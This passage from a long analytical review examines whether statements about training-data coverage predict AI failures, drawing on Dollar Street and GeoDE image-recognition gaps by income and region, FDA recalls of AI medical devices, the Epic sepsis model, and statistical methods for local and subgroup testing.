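If accuracy depended only on income, Europe would still be 11 to 14 points ahead of Africa, given the 25.7-point difference between low and high incomes and the regional income mixes in the table. The exact lead would depend on the accuracy for medium incomes. Income alone could therefore produce a large part of the regional gap. But more than half of the low-income photographs come from Africa, so part of the apparent effect of income may be an effect of region.

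Comparing homes within one country separates the effect of income from that of country. DeVries and colleagues analyzed the 2,221 photographs from India and found that accuracy rose with income there too. India's share of the training data is the same for every Indian home, so a breakdown of the data by country could not have predicted this difference.

The test is small, however. Its version of Dollar Street covered 264 homes, with an average of about 77 photographs each. At that rate, the Indian photographs came from roughly 29 homes, and the around 200 photographs in each income group came from about three. A few unusually dark or cluttered homes could create or hide a trend.

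DeVries and colleagues conclude that both location and income matter. This seems right, but their data can't show which matters more. One clear advantage of income for forecasting is that it can distinguish between households in the same country.

A country's share of a dataset is also a poor proxy for income. In Re-LAION, the number of captions from a country had a correlation of 0.84 with the size of its economy but only 0.22 with its output per person. A large country with many poor households can therefore supply many pictures, but nobody knows how many come from poor homes because web photographs don't include data on household income.

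### What the misrecognised photographs look like

Gustafson and colleagues also examined why recognition gets worse. Annotators compared each of about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with three typical pictures of the same kind of object and marked how it differed, choosing from a list of 16 factors that included colour, pose, lighting and texture.

For each factor, the researchers calculated an error ratio:

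error ratio = (P(factor | error) − P(factor)) / P(factor)

Unusual texture was 88% more common among the photographs CLIP misrecognised than among all photographs. Partly hidden objects were 76% more common, and objects that appeared small were 73% more common. Texture, partly hidden objects and dark lighting were the factors most associated with errors in low-income homes and in Africa. Annotators marked unusual texture in 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes and 2.0% of those from high-income homes.

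Photo resolution had almost no correlation with accuracy. For models trained on a large version of ImageNet, the number of training images of each object type correlated only weakly with accuracy, at less than 0.25. How much the objects varied mattered more. The drop in accuracy between incomes was three times as large for the quarter of object types that differed most between rich and poor homes as for the quarter that differed least. Roofs, for example, differ a great deal, while pens hardly differ at all.

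The way the researchers chose typical pictures weakens this evidence somewhat. They usually chose the photographs that an ImageNet-trained classifier had recognised with the most confidence. Photographs marked as different therefore differed from those that such a classifier recognises well, which made some association with errors almost inevitable.

A small intervention supports the finding on texture. Gustafson and colleagues compared an ordinary ImageNet model with one trained to rely less on texture. Among photographs that annotators had marked for texture, accuracy rose from 25.2% to 29.3% in low-income homes and from 18.6% to 21.6% in Africa. The country mix was the same for both models, so a coverage statement would not have predicted the improvement. But texture can't be the whole explanation, because about 90% of the photographs from low-income homes were not marked for it.

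### Labels that fit one culture

Some of the recorded errors may be correct answers, because Dollar Street often labels things by what people use them for. A clay pot that keeps food cool can be labeled "refrigerator", and a straw mat can be labeled "bed". A system that answers "clay pot" is then marked wrong even though it identified the object correctly.

Labels that don't fit the objects can create an accuracy gap on their own. Suppose a system correctly names 80% of objects in both rich and poor homes, but the labels fit the objects in 95% of the photographs from rich homes and 75% of those from poor homes. If an answer counts as correct only when the label fits, measured accuracy is 76% for rich homes and 60% for poor ones.

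Estimates of how often the label doesn't match the photograph vary widely. Nwatu and colleagues used language models to name the object in each photograph, compared the name with the label, and found a mismatch for 38% of photographs on average across topics. In the study by Gustafson and colleagues, human annotators rejected 18% of the labels. A second group disagreed with a little under half of those rejected labels, which suggests that most people would dispute the label on about 9% of all the photographs. The two teams used different sets of objects, and the language models may have counted a more specific name as a mismatch.

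The second group included people from the regions where the photographs came from, who disagreed with the disputed labels 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for people from elsewhere. Gustafson and colleagues conclude that regional differences in the meaning of words are not a major problem. They may be right, but the labels could still be wrong, since people in the region also objected to them. The labels with the most disagreement included toilet paper, refrigerators and toothbrushes, and households can use very different things for these purposes.

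Nwatu and colleagues tested how much the labels matter by replacing each one with a description of the object's function, such as "an object that provides a place to sleep". They measured recall, the share of the correct photographs that a model retrieved for each description. The gap in recall between richer and poorer homes fell by a median of 6 percentage points across topics with CLIP, and by 11 points with SigLIP 2, a Google model from 2025.

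Overall recall also fell, because the descriptions retrieved wrong objects, such as plates and cutlery for a dishwasher. Part of the narrower gap could therefore reflect worse results for rich homes. Combining the label with the object's function worked better. With CLIP, recall rose markedly for poorer homes and fell only slightly for richer ones. This is good evidence that culturally narrow labels inflate the measured gap, although nobody has established by how much.

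### Better models, wider gaps

If thin coverage were the main problem, one might expect models trained on billions of web pictures to have largely overcome it. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models, from older ones trained on about a million ImageNet photographs to versions of CLIP trained on two billion pictures with captions. They defined the geographic gap as the largest difference in accuracy between any two regions:

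gap = max |Pᵢ − Pⱼ|

where Pᵢ is accuracy in region i. On Dollar Street, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet came with only about half a point of improvement. Accuracy rose almost twice as fast in Europe as in Africa, so the gap between them more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest.

Some of that increase is arithmetic, since a model that recognises very little anywhere can't have a large gap. The newer models were also more accurate for African households, but the improvement was smaller than for European ones. The increase in the gap is smaller when the comparison is with ordinary older models. ResNets, a widely used older family, had an average gap of 14.5 points, and the best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0.

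On GeoDE, the corresponding gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points, and progress on ImageNet had no clear relationship with the gap. The difference between the two collections makes sense given that Ramaswamy and colleagues' instructions for GeoDE photographs ruled out dark pictures, hidden objects and small objects, all of which Gustafson and colleagues linked to errors. GeoDE also has none of the 100 rare objects, such as calabashes and earthen pots, that Nwatu and colleagues looked for in popular datasets. A buyer who saw only the GeoDE results could easily underestimate how badly a model would do in a poor household.

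The income gap persists in later models. SigLIP 2 improved greatly with the new labels, which implies that it still had a sizeable income gap with ordinary labels. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to rank models by how well they will handle unfamiliar data, includes a test on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs. Better models were more accurate at every income level, but their accuracy improved more on photographs from high-income homes.

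Tests of general-purpose AI models also provide some indirect evidence. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested how well models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could locate footage. Average scores were 42.7% higher on material from YouTube, which was mostly European and American, than on material from the Chinese site Bilibili. This might reflect a weakness on Chinese scenes, but the two sites may also host different kinds of footage, and locating footage is a different task from recognising objects.

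### Changing the country mix

To test whether missing pictures cause the errors, several teams added them to the training data.

Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a classifier on 38,353 ImageNet photographs, then replaced 29,820 of them with GeoDE photographs from all six regions. Accuracy on new GeoDE photographs rose from 62.7% to 86.7% for Africa, but also from 69.9% to 90.0% for Europe, which ImageNet already covered well. Most of the improvement for Africa therefore probably came from training on photographs taken the same way as the test photographs, although the gap between Europe and Africa shrank from 7.2 points to 3.3.

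The researchers also added photographs from one region at a time, keeping the total number of photographs the same. Accuracy rose in both the added region and Europe, but more in the added region. This is better evidence that photographs from a region improve recognition there, beyond the benefit of matching the style of the test.

The larger training change also raised average accuracy on Dollar Street, whose photographs come from a different source, from 60% to 69% across 13 kinds of object. The more varied data didn't help with every kind. Accuracy rose from 19% to 36% for cleaning equipment, but fell from 89% to 85% for stoves and from 76% to 68% for dustbins.

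Even very limited retraining can help. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained model on part of Dollar Street. The gap between regions fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points on other Dollar Street photographs and from 4.9 to 1.6 points on GeoDE. Average accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 23% to 77%.

An improvement that large suggests the model's representations already contained much of the information it needed. Some of the gain may also come from learning how Dollar Street uses its labels, such as calling a cooling pot a refrigerator, but that can't explain the improvement on GeoDE, which has its own labels. A developer who reads that a model was trained mostly on Western photographs shouldn't assume that its weakness in Africa is hard to fix.

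The largest experiment changed the languages in the data. Developers of models like CLIP often keep only pictures with English captions, which removes many pictures from countries where people write in other languages. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained three models on English-captioned pictures only and three on pictures from all over the web, with the captions translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion examples during training. The table shows average accuracy.

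| Test | English captions only | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |

The English-only models did worse than those trained on broader data on all three international tests but better on ImageNet, so a developer who chose by ImageNet score would have picked a model that works less well for much of the world. On Dollar Street, the broader data raised accuracy in South America and Africa and lowered it in North America and Europe.

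A reader who knew only that a model's captions were all in English could have predicted the direction of these differences, which makes this one of the clearest cases where a simple statement about image data would have been a useful warning. The statement would have helped little in predicting the size of the problem. The gap between the lowest and highest income groups was 32.5 points with English captions and 27.4 points with all languages, so restoring the pictures with non-English captions closed only about a sixth of it.

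Some of the remaining gap may come from labels, differences in how homes look, and the small number of poor households shown on the web in any language.

Pouget and colleagues also trained models on the same worldwide pictures with captions in their original languages. The country mix was the same as in the translated version, but accuracy was 48.8% on Dollar Street and 46.2% on landmarks, closer to the English-only results. They tested all the models with English labels, which suited the translated captions better.

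The order of training also mattered, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found for gender. Pouget and colleagues divided training equally between the English-only and worldwide data in several ways. Accuracy on landmarks was about 48% when they mixed the two throughout or used the worldwide data last, and 45% when they used the English data last. But using the English data last gave the highest ImageNet accuracy of the three, 70.7%.

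Even a statement that English made up half of the original data may not describe what the model learned from. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024), a related study of translated captions, notes that developers usually run web data through an automatic quality filter, and that a filter biased towards English will remove more of the data in other languages. The country or language mix is useful for a forecast only if it describes the data left after filtering.

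## Do the records of cleared medical devices predict which ones fail in use?

Medical device records are the closest thing to a test of whether documentation predicts failure in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes recalls as well as summaries of the evidence behind the AI devices it allows onto the market, so researchers can match the two. Devices whose summaries report no clinical study have had more recalls. But few summaries describe the patients in the data, and no published analysis traces a recall to a group or place that the data left out.

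Nearly all of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) pathway, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not to test it on new patients. A recall is a company's removal or correction of a product that the FDA considers in violation of the law (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*). It can therefore be a software fix as well as a withdrawal, and companies nearly always start it themselves.

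### Matching summaries to recalls

For *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues looked up 950 AI devices in the FDA's recall database in November 2024. From each device's summary, they recorded whether the manufacturer had reported a prospective trial, a test on existing data or no clinical validation. They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event and found 182 events involving 60 devices. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance.

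The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation as for devices with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). If companies recalled 3% of devices with reported validation, they would have recalled about 8% of the others. The estimate adjusts for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty.

Recalls were more strongly associated with the type of company than with validation. The odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for publicly traded manufacturers (2.4 to 14.6), which made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. Large companies may also sell more units and have more staff to log complaints, which would lead them to report more faults even if their products were no worse.

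*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices from authorisation to August 2024. The table shows how many were recalled.

| Clinical study, according to the summary | Recalled | Not recalled | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None conducted | 17 | 201 | 7.8% |
| Not stated | 13 | 167 | 7.2% |
| Reported | 13 | 492 | 2.6% |
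| All devices | 43 | 860 | 4.8% |

Predicting a recall for every device without a reported study would have identified 30 of the 43 recalled devices. Only 7.5% of the 398 predictions would have been correct, but that is still higher than the overall recall rate of 4.8%.

A simpler rule that ignores the evidence does better. Flagging every product that combines software with hardware such as a scanner, rather than being software alone, would have flagged 239 products and caught 29 of the recalled devices, so 12.1% of the warnings would have been right. Anyone can see whether a product has hardware, so documentation has to predict recalls better than this kind of informed guess.

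Ren and colleagues also estimated the effect of each characteristic while adjusting for the others. They report hazard ratios, which compare the rate of recall over time between two kinds of device. The ratio was 4.45 (interval 1.92 to 10.66) for products with hardware and 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) for those whose summaries didn't state whether there had been a study. The second interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, but the researchers still describe missing information as one of the most significant factors because they required only an 80% probability that a ratio was above 1.

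For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported problems, the model's estimated chance of a recall within a year is 3.7% with a clinical study (interval 1.2% to 12.7%) and 4.9% without one (1.6% to 16.8%). The two intervals mostly overlap.

Hardware may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for it, so if products with hardware were less likely to have a clinical study, some of the recalls they linked to missing validation were due to the hardware. But Ren and colleagues' estimate may be too low. Their method is designed to pull weak effects towards zero, and their model adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers had reported. If poor testing causes problems that lead to a recall, this adjustment removes part of the effect of poor testing from the estimate.

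The counts of recalls are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues searched less than three months later with only 47 more devices on their list, but they found 60 recalled devices, compared with 43 in the earlier search. The count evidently depends on how each team chooses to match devices to recalls.

### A cause of faults or a sign of a weak developer?

Even a strong association would not prove that clinical studies prevent faults. Careful companies may run more studies and also write better software, so a missing study could indicate a careless company without having caused the fault.

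Suppose careful companies make 500 devices, run a study for 80% of them and recall 2%. Careless companies make another 500, run a study for 30% and recall 8%. Suppose also that the studies have no effect on recalls. Of the 550 devices with a study, 20 would be recalled (3.6%), compared with 30 of the 450 without one (6.7%). The recall rate is nearly twice as high for devices without a study, even though making the careless companies run more studies would not prevent any recalls.

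A hospital choosing between products could still treat a missing study as a warning, since it only needs to know which products are likely to have trouble. But neither Lee and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues can establish whether studies reduce faults, which a regulator needs to know when deciding whether to require them.

A study may also exist without appearing in the summary. For 180 of the 903 devices, the summary doesn't indicate whether a study was done. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) point out in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that a lack of published evidence doesn't necessarily mean weak oversight, because the FDA also monitors devices through channels that aren't public.

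### The recorded causes

Lee and colleagues sorted the 182 recall events by the cause manufacturers gave. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109, delays or loss of function for 44, physical hazards for 14 and biochemical hazards for 13. The categories don't show whether any of the diagnostic errors were concentrated in one group of patients.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports 113 recalls of 40 devices and describes an example for each. In two cases, lubricating grease caused marks on head scans. Other products flipped images, gave the wrong radiation dose or brought up a different patient's scan. None of the 40 examples mentions a demographic group or a region. The closest example is a program whose "low sensitivity" delayed diagnosis and treatment, but the description doesn't identify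 the patients whose disease it missed.

Those examples leave out most of the 113 recalls, since one device alone had 27. Chen, Teng and colleagues cover every recall in their sample, but classify each only by the FDA's standard label for its root cause. Of 162 recalls of AI devices, 42% had the label "software design", and for another 23% the company was still investigating the cause. The FDA's 42 labels include ones for packaging, storage and expiry dates, but none for training data or for a mismatch between the data and the patients. If a company recalled a product because it failed on dark skin, the recall would probably have the label "software design".

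Manufacturers also draw most of the conclusions about causes, and the FDA checks whether their reasoning makes sense. A company that never compared results between groups would have no reason to name a gap between them as a cause.

Ren and colleagues used reports of problems from an American database and from safety notices in 18 European countries. Among recalled devices, the most common reports concerned how people had used the product (12 devices), software faults (11) and wrong or unexpected output (10). They suggest that usage problems may arise when a clinic differs from the setting the product was built for. That would be a distribution shift, but the category covers any use the manufacturer didn't expect, so the count of 12 doesn't show how often distribution shift occurred.

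### Why recalls miss subgroup failures

A recall requires someone to notice a fault, and subgroup failures are hard to notice one patient at a time. For example, a device might miss 10% of cancers in most patients but 20% in a group that makes up 5% of patients. A hospital that sees 200 cancers a year would see about ten in that group, and the device would miss two of them instead of one. The hospital would need records of roughly 100 such cancers to be reasonably sure of the difference, which would take ten years to collect. It would also have to record which patients belong to the group and compare the results.

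A broken locking mechanism, by contrast, stops the scanner for everyone on the same day.

Companies can also correct a model without a recall. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that manufacturers had not labelled as recalls. If a developer retrained a model on data from more varied patients and released the new version as routine maintenance, the correction would not appear in their data. A performance gap between patient groups also doesn't necessarily break the law, especially if the manufacturer never claimed equal performance.

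The absence of recalls for subgroup failure is therefore poor evidence that devices work equally well for everyone, and the link between missing studies and recalls mostly reflects general product quality.

### What the summaries report about patients

A better test would compare recalls with the patient information in the summaries. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, collected this information for the same 903 devices that Ren and colleagues later followed.

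| Information in the summary | All 903 devices | The 43 recalled devices |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study | 505 (56%) | 13 (30%) |
| Study with information by sex | 145 (16%) | 1 (2%) |
| Study with information by age | 117 (13%) | 2 (5%) |

Recalled devices had less information about subgroups, mainly because fewer of them had a study. Among devices with a study, 29% had information by sex, compared with 1 of the 13 recalled ones. Thirteen devices picked at random would include at most one with this information about 7% of the time. For age, the figures were 23% and 2 of 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

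This information also describes the patients in a test, so a reader still can't tell how many women the model learned from.

Summaries report race and skin tone even less often. Lin and colleagues examined 691 devices cleared by July 2023 and found that only 31 summaries (4.5%) described the demographics of the patients studied. Sixty (8.7%) reported a bias assessment, and of these, 17 covered race or ethnicity and one covered skin tone. Bias assessments have become more common, with 19% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards reporting one, compared with 2.5% of earlier devices.

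We could hardly tell from recalls whether demographic information predicts anything, because so few devices disclosed it. If the 31 devices with demographics had the same recall rate as the rest, fewer than two of them would have been recalled. A rate twice or half as high would be hard to distinguish from that.

There is almost no evidence about how these devices affect patients' health. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices to registered trials, of which 12 had posted results. Only three trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Another 28 measured accuracy or a similar stand-in. Nine of the 34 reported any results by subgroup, most often by sex or age. Three did so by race or ethnicity and none by language.

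The true number of trials is probably somewhat higher. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trial registrations through links in the FDA's summaries. This method would miss trials that began after clearance, although they also searched for published studies of patient outcomes. Even if there were several times as many trials, most devices would still have none.

### Accuracy at home and away

Studies of accuracy in clinics can detect failures that never lead to a recall. Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, reviewed 171 studies of medical AI that regulators had approved or clinics were already using. In each study, clinicians had judged the same cases as the AI. The review compared models tested in the country or city where they were developed with models tested elsewhere. The table also shows results for several groups of patients.

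| Patients | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same country or city as development | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Elsewhere | 74.1% | 76.3% |
| China and the United States | 83.2% | 77.7% |
| Other countries | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| White and Asian | 82.0% | 78.1% |
| Black and multiracial | 79.7% | 79.2% |
| High- and upper-middle-income countries | 81.6% | 77.5% |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% |

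AI was 5.6 percentage points more accurate than clinicians where it was developed and 2.2 points less accurate elsewhere, although the second difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). Here, a fact as basic as where a model was developed seems to be a useful warning.

However, the comparison has a serious weakness because the models tested at home were not the same ones tested away. If the away group included older models or harder diagnoses, its accuracy would be lower even if no model became less accurate when moved. The clinicians' results make this less likely, because their accuracy was only one point lower on the away cases. But a case can be hard for software and easy for a doctor, as the Stanford dermatology test showed. The 8.8-point difference between home and away also has no margin of error, because the reported tests compare AI with clinicians within each setting.

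"Away" includes other cities in the same country, and a list of the countries in the training data would give no reason for concern about those cities. The place of development is also only a proxy for where the training data came from, since a company in Boston can train a model on data from patients in Seoul.

The results for demographic groups are much weaker. AI was less accurate for each under-represented group, by 2.3 to 4.9 points, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Only about eight of the studies took place in lower-middle-income countries, and none in low-income ones. When a study didn't report race, Chen, Li and Lin inferred it from the country. A Black patient in Britain could therefore count as White, and such errors would tend to hide a real gap.

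They also had to exclude 339 of the 510 studies they identified, because these lacked enough information about patients or performance. Their search covered 1998 to January 2024, so the averages mix early systems with much newer ones and provide little evidence about medical uses of today's general-purpose models.

### The Epic sepsis model

One widely used product shows what can go wrong even at a prominent American hospital. More than half of American hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. In 2018, Epic added a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages organs and is often fatal.

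Epic's information sheet for its sepsis prediction model gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552), and only about 12% of its alerts were correct.

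Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed the discrepancy on how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a stricter definition and ignored alerts that came after clinicians had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong given its definition of sepsis.

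A reader who knew that doctors often recognise sepsis late could have foreseen this from a sentence about how Epic had labelled the cases. A breakdown of the training patients by race or region would not have helped.

Later work showed that the model's accuracy depended heavily on when it made its predictions. In a study of 77,000 patients, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was partly detecting doctors' suspicions of sepsis.

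Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for earlier external tests. In a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once (Malcom, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). This resembles the effect of disease mix in dermatology.

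Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can train further on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in live use on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 and they measured 0.82 to 0.92, so this time the stated performance was a fair guide. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

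It was less useful for predicting how well the model would perform at a particular hospital. AUROC was 0.82 at the University of Michigan and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, although both had trained the model on their own past patients. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its alert cut-off at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so a hospital that copied Emory's cut-off could miss many more cases. Even with cut-offs suited to each site, at most 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. Performance followed the underlying rate of sepsis, and the researchers found no major differences that age, sex, race or ethnicity alone could explain.

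Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, after training it on about 250,000 earlier visits to the same system. Under the definition of sepsis used in training, AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients. White patients made up about 70% of the test visits and Black patients 12%. If the training visits had a similar mix, a forecast based on those shares would have wrongly favored White patients.

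The likely reason is how ill the patients were. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of White patients' visits and 2.1% of Black patients' visits, and the model generally did better in groups where sepsis was rarer. AUROC was 0.92 for people whom the emergency department sent home and 0.75 for those it admitted. The overall AUROC of 0.89 overstates how well the model worked for admitted patients, because 68% of all visits ended with the patient going home. Changing the definition of sepsis produced overall AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.94, a wider range than the differences between racial groups.

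By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to figures from Epic that Wong, Currey and colleagues cite. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

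## What predicts failure better than a coverage statement?

The most reliable way to forecast how a model will perform for a group of people is to test it on labelled cases from that group, in the place where people will use it. Such tests are expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper substitutes, which differ in what they need and which failures they miss.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
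|---|---|---|
| Local test | Labelled cases from the place of use | Too few cases from rare groups |
| Developer's results by subgroup | Labelled test data for each subgroup | Local cases may be harder or easier |
| Estimate without local labels | Unlabelled local cases and the model's outputs | Misses confident mistakes |
| Monitoring after release | Outputs from live use, and preferably outcomes | Detects a failure only once it has begun |

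### Testing on local cases

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether a model is less accurate for one group of patients than for another. If the true accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the clinic needs roughly

n = (z_α + z_β)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

labelled cases in each group. This is the formula used earlier for speakers, with p(1 − p) as the variance of an answer that is either right or wrong. For a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, (z_α + z_β)² is about 7.85. If the accuracies are 85% and 75%,

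n = 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) / 0.1² ≈ 247

or about 250 cases in each group. Telling 85% from 80% takes about 900. Extra cases from the larger group help a little. If the clinic has so many of them that it knows that group's accuracy almost exactly, about 150 cases from the smaller group are enough to detect the ten-point gap.

A group that makes up 5% of patients supplies 250 of every 5,000 patients. But to compare how many cancers the model misses, the clinic needs 250 patients from that group who have cancer. If 2% of patients have cancer, finding them means going through 250,000 patients' records. Rare subgroups often go untested for this reason. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* that large enough labelled samples may not exist for rare conditions, under-represented subgroups, new scanners or individual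 clinics.

Many published tests are too small to measure a model's performance reliably even for patients as a whole. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* cites a review of 78 external validation studies from 2010, in which 46% had fewer than a suggested minimum of 100 patients with the outcome. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley and colleagues still describe many such studies as too small, and recommend calculating the sample size for each model and setting instead of using a rule of thumb.

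Even a small test can reveal a severe failure. If a clinic expects 80% accuracy and the model gets 30 of 60 cases right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 63%, well below the expected 80%.

Unlabelled cases can also make performance estimates more precise when labels are scarce. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) uses the models' scores for each unlabelled case to estimate how likely each answer is. On hospital records, this made estimates of subgroup performance 5.3 times as precise for sex, 2.6 times for race and 2.4 times for age, compared with using the labelled cases alone. Because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, a 2.4-fold improvement is equivalent to having nearly six times as many labels.

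A hospital that can't run any test can estimate how a model will perform from how much other models' performance usually drops in new settings. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, reports that AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on patients from elsewhere, though only a third of the studies had tested their models on such patients. This typical drop is another baseline for judging how well a coverage statement predicts failure.

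Some statisticians think researchers demand external validation too readily. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* argues that it may not be needed immediately if the development data is large and representative of the target population, and the developers tested the model properly on it. This is the best argument for relying on a coverage statement, but "representative" here includes how people measured the outcome and the model's inputs, which coverage statements rarely describe. Epic's first sepsis model would not have met this condition at Michigan, where the researchers defined sepsis differently.

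### Results by subgroup from the developer

A developer usually has far more labelled data than a clinic, so its disaggregated evaluation can include groups that no single clinic could test. The results are harder to interpret than they look. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups, because some groups' cases are harder to predict.

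Suppose some patients have clear test results and others have ambiguous ones. The best possible model correctly diagnoses 95% of the clear cases and 70% of the ambiguous ones, since patients with identical results sometimes have different diagnoses. The table shows two ways the model's accuracy could be ten percentage points lower for group B than for group A.

| | Group A | Group B, harder cases | Group B, faulty model |
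|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clear cases | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Accuracy on clear cases | 95% | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy on ambiguous cases | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Group A's accuracy with this mix of cases | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Gap after matching the mix | – | 0 points | 10 points |

The overall results are 90% and 80% in both columns. In the "harder cases" column, the whole gap comes from the mix of cases, and more training data from group B would not reduce it. In the "faulty model" column, the mixes are the same and the model does worse on both kinds of case for group B, so the developer has something to fix.

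Pfohl and colleagues use a more general version of this calculation. They reweight the whole test population to match the subgroup on some characteristic, then subtract the reweighted performance from the subgroup's own. The right characteristic depends on why the groups differ. If patients with the same measurements have the same risk in every group, matching on the measurements explains the gap. If a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, matching on the diagnosis explains it, provided the model doesn't use group membership as an input. If the same measurements imply different risks in different groups, neither is enough to explain the gap.

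In American census data, matching people on their recorded characteristics explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income than in predicting public health insurance coverage. For insurance, including each person's group as an input improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the relationship between characteristics and insurance differed by group.

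Matching can also hide the effect of thin coverage. If the training data had few ambiguous cases, the model might get only 60% of them right in both groups when 70% was possible. Overall accuracy would then be 88% for group A and 74% for group B with the mixes in the first two columns of the table. The gap after matching would still be zero, even though better training could have narrowed the raw gap from 14 points to 10. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish a poor fit caused by under-representation from unavoidable difficulty.

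The raw gap matters more than the matched gap for forecasting failure, because patients in a group with harder cases still get more wrong answers, whatever the cause. A clinic can make a better forecast by weighting the developer's accuracy on each kind of case by how often the clinic sees that kind, as in the disease-by-disease calculation for dermatology.

The same arithmetic shows which part of the forecast a coverage statement leaves out. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) analyses what happens when only the shares of the groups change. With two groups,

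change in overall error = (new share − old share) × (error in group 1 − error in group 2)

where the shares are those of group 1. Suppose that group 1 makes up 5% of the original data and 40% of a clinic's patients, and that the model errs on 30% of its cases and 20% of the others. The overall error then rises by 0.35 × 10, or 3.5 percentage points. If the model errs equally often in both groups, nothing changes, and if it errs less in group 1, the overall error falls. A coverage statement gives the old share, and the clinic has its own records for the new one. The error rates have to come from a test.

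Developers don't always make clear which groups they tested. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) note that a claim of multilingual support doesn't show which languages were tested, and propose that reports list them. Their example card for a small Qwen model names 63 languages but doesn't break down the benchmark scores by language, so it is in effect a coverage statement for the tests.

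### Forecasts without local labels

Many clinics have plenty of unlabelled cases. Researchers have tried several ways to estimate a model's accuracy from these cases, all of which also use labelled data similar to the training data.

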